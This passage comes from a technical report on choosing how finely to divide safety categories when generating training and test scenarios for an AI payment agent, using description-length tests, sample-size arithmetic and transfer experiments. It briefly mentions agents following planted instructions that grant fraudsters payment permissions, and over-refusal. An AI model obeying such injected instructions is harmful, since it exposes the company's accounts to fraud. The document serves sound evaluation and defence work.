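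Li and Abe choose a cut through the tree, which is a set of nodes that covers every leaf exactly once. The best cut gives the shortest total description of the model and the data, measured in bits. In their example, with ten observations, the description takes 29.19 bits with seven separate nouns, 28.07 with one animal class, and 28.05 with one class for birds and another for insects, so the two-class cut is best by 0.02 bits.

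The use of this method for safety categories is an adaptation. Li and Abe describe which noun appears, whereas a developer would describe which runs of an agent failed. A list of n runs with failure rate p takes about n × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Two children with separate rates p₁ and p₂ can't take more bits than they would with one shared rate, and they usually take fewer. The extra rate also has to be written down. Its standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so it deserves about log₂ √n bits of precision, which is ½ log₂ n. The developer should therefore split the category if

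n H(p) − n₁ H(p₁) − n₂ H(p₂) > ½ log₂ n

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two children, n is their sum, and p is the failure rate over all n runs.

Suppose the developer runs the agent 100 times on changed bank details, where it fails 30% of the time, and 100 times on duplicate invoices, where it fails 10% of the time. Within overcharges, it fails 15% of the time when a supplier raises an agreed price and 25% when a supplier adds an item that nobody ordered.

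| Failure rates | Bits with one rate | Bits with two rates | Saved | Cost of extra rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 144.4 | 135.0 | 9.4 | 3.8 | Split |
| 15% and 25% | 144.4 | 142.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 | Don't split |

The second decision could change with more data. If the rates stayed at 15% and 25%, splitting would become worthwhile at about 190 runs per child. "Don't split" therefore means that the evidence is too weak so far, not that the agent has been shown to handle both kinds of overcharge equally well.

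With 200 runs, this test is about as strict as a significance test at the 2% level, so a developer using a significance test would usually reach the same decision. The description-length test extends more naturally to a whole tree.

Testing a whole tree involves many comparisons, so some pairs will be split by chance. The 200-leaf tree in the earlier budget example has 400 pairs of siblings at its third level. With 62 runs per leaf and no real differences anywhere, the test would still split about 11 pairs. Li and Abe calculate the bits needed to describe each extra rate from the whole sample, which here would be 12,400 runs. This raises the saving needed to justify a split from 3.5 bits to 6.8 and reduces the expected number of false splits to about one. It also makes the test less sensitive. With only 62 runs each, splitting the children with rates of 10% and 30% would save 5.8 bits, which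 is below the new threshold, so they would stay together.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, use a different test on a similar tree. They group a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills, then check whether a model's accuracy at each node is significantly below a chosen threshold. If a node is weak but one of its children is not, the search moves down to locate the weakness. They don't correct for the number of tests, but suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold. Their method finds categories where the model falls below a fixed standard, which suits a developer with a target failure rate, while the description-length test finds siblings that differ, even if both are acceptable.

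### How many runs a leaf needs

The fifth question is partly a matter of arithmetic. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent runs. For a rate of 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or 62 runs after rounding up. A margin of 5 points takes 246. Even with 62 runs in each of two leaves, the difference between their rates has a margin of about 14 points.

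The runs have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one scenario aren't. In its system card, OpenAI calculates confidence intervals by resampling a model's attempts at the same problems, and warns that these intervals can be too narrow because they leave out much of the variation between problems.

Applying the design effect from the NodeSyn analysis, a developer who runs each scenario five times, with a correlation of 0.4 between outcomes, needs 160 runs (five on each of 32 scenarios) instead of 62. The correlation also affects the description-length test. If the 100 runs for each child come from only ten scenarios, with ten runs each, they carry about as much information as 22 independent runs. The saving for rates of 10% and 30% then falls from 9.4 bits to about 2.0, below the adjusted cost of 2.7, so the developer should no longer split.

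Suppose a developer has a budget of 12,000 trajectories and sets aside 62 per leaf for testing. At the third level, testing 200 leaves would take 12,400 trajectories, leaving nothing for training. At the second level, testing 40 leaves would take 2,480 and leave 238 training trajectories per leaf. The developer could also divide only the payment categories to the third level and leave the rest of the tree at the second.

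Leaf categories with few examples do more harm when they serve as labels. When Seo and colleagues trained classifiers on 8 of the TACOS classes, with 200 examples each, average accuracy was 76.1%. With all 21 classes and 200 examples each, it was 73.9%. When they spread roughly the original 1,600 examples over all 21 classes, about 75 each, accuracy fell to 64.9%. Most of the drop came from having fewer examples per class.

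*Scientific Data Analysis for Class-Informatics in Computational Taxonomy* (2026) already combines an information test with a minimum sample size to divide measurements such as the petal widths of irises. It stops dividing a branch when a split adds too little information or when the branch holds too few samples.

### Whether training on one child protects its sibling

The sixth question is the only one about the trained agent, and answering it takes the most resources. For fake addresses and hijacked threads, the developer would train three copies of the same model on equal numbers of trajectories: one copy on only fake addresses, one on only hijacked threads, and one on an equal mixture. The developer would then test all three on new scenarios of both kinds and on harmless requests.

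Suppose the untrained agent pays the criminal in 25% of hijacked threads. Training on hijacked threads lowers this to 8%, and training on fake addresses lowers it to 9%. Generating scenarios for both leaves would then add almost nothing. If training on fake addresses lowered the rate only to 20%, the developer should keep generating both. The result may also depend on which leaf is used for training and which for testing. An agent that has learned to distrust a genuine thread may handle a fake address easily, while one that has learned to spot fake addresses may trust any message from the right address.

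No study of agent safety has run this test on sibling leaves. Transfer was uneven in the visual grounding experiments, which is a reason to use more than one test set.

Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that weak categories are a good target for training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and a small DeepSeek model on coding, using equal amounts of data from each of several methods. One method generated data from a general description of the subject, and the others from lists of specific weaknesses. On mathematics, data aimed at *EvalTree*'s weak nodes raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data from the general description. It also beat data aimed at the weaknesses found by two earlier methods, one of which sorts questions into a flat list of about 20 skills.

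This is encouraging but doesn't settle the question for safety. Some of the gain may come from variety, since a prompt that draws on several weaknesses produces more varied problems than one general description. As with TreeSynth, a gain in mathematics doesn't show whether the same approach would cause over-refusal in an agent. Zeng and colleagues also didn't check whether training on one node helped its siblings.

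Because this test requires several training runs, a developer should probably save it for divisions where the cheaper questions give conflicting answers.

### Branches of different depths

The six questions will have different answers in different parts of the tree, so the branches should often end at different levels. TACOS, for example, divides safe clinical questions down to a fourth level because the chatbot needs a different combination of sources for each class, but it stops at the third level for unsafe messages.

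Branch depth varies more in *ATLAS* (2026), a taxonomy of 54,387 software repositories. One path runs through all eight ranks to a narrow kind of design system, while another ends at the fourth rank below the root. A fixed maximum depth like TreeSynth's still helps limit cost, but a developer shouldn't extend every branch to that limit just to make the tree look even.

Where to stop can also depend on whether the tests start from the top or the bottom of the taxonomy. Suppose supplier payments and customer refunds each have two children, one with a failure rate of 10% and the other with 30%, and each of the four children gets 100 runs. Both parents then average 20%. A developer who starts at the top sees no difference between supplier payments and refunds, and may stop there. Li and Abe's procedure starts with the leaves and merges siblings only when that shortens the description. It would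 keep all four children, because keeping each pair separate saves 9.4 bits and adds only 4.3. But the developer has to generate and run scenarios for the lowest level before deciding whether to keep it, so a pilot with a few branches makes more sense than a full tree.

After training, the developer can check whether the whole tree is too deep. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) deepens a tree in stages to help a classifier with the groups it handles worst. It merges a difficult child group with its sibling if the child has too few examples, and stops adding levels if accuracy on the worst group falls too far below the best result so far. It measures this accuracy on the second-stage groups at every depth, because they stay large enough to give reliable figures. A developer could similarly retrain the agent after adding a level, then compare failure rates for the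 second-level categories with those from before. If the highest failure rate rises, the extra level has probably left too few examples in each category.

### Rare harms with severe consequences

The description-length test counts failures but ignores how severe they are. Suppose the agent pays a duplicate invoice in 1% of runs, and in 3% it follows a planted instruction and gives a fraudster permission to make payments from the company's account. With 100 runs each, separate rates save only 0.8 bits, well below the 3.8 bits that a second rate adds to the description, so the test would merge the two. But if the average loss is £500 from a duplicate payment and £200,000 from the fraudster's access, the expected losses are £5 and £6,000 per run, so the second harm clearly deserves its own leaf.

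OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes sorting an agent's tasks and actions by how severe the possible harm is and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying the wrong pair of shoes is an inconvenience, which OpenAI addresses by asking the user to confirm the purchase. The possible harm from access to a bank account is much more severe and much harder to reverse. A developer could apply the same two criteria to the payment categories and exempt those with the most severe and least reversible harm from the statistical test.

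The exemption guarantees that the training and test sets include such scenarios, but it doesn't make the failure rate easier to measure. An agent with no failures in 62 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 5%, and if the true rate is 1%, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Developers should therefore use severe leaves sparingly and give each a larger share of the test runs. They should also protect these actions with controls outside the model, such as a payment system that blocks the agent from granting any permissions.

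### When to generate separately but merge the labels

The six questions can lead to different decisions about scenarios, labels and reported results. Whether to generate separate scenarios depends mainly on responses, tasks and transfer in training. Whether to use separate labels depends mainly on whether people can agree on them and whether anyone would act on the distinction. Whether to report a separate result for each child category depends on failure rates and the budget.

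HaloGuard shows that a developer can keep a fine division for generation and a coarse one for labels. For the payment categories, the answers might lead to these decisions:

| Division | Main evidence | Generation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details and duplicate invoices | Different responses, and failure rates of 30% and 10% | Separate | Separate |
| Fake addresses and hijacked threads | Same response under the developer's policy, but different tasks and poor transfer | Separate | Merged |
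| Raised prices and added items | Same response, similar tasks, and no clear difference in failure rates | Merged | Merged |
| Duplicate payments and permission for a fraudster | Too few failures to compare, but a far greater loss | Separate | Separate |
| Pounds and euros | Same response and nearly identical tasks | Merged | Merged |

For the second row, the developer can store each scenario with the prompt that produced it, as NodeSyn stores its queries with their keywords. If the agent later starts paying criminals in hijacked threads, the developer can still find those scenarios by searching the prompts. The generating model may not have written what the prompt asked for, so somebody should read a sample before relying on the results.
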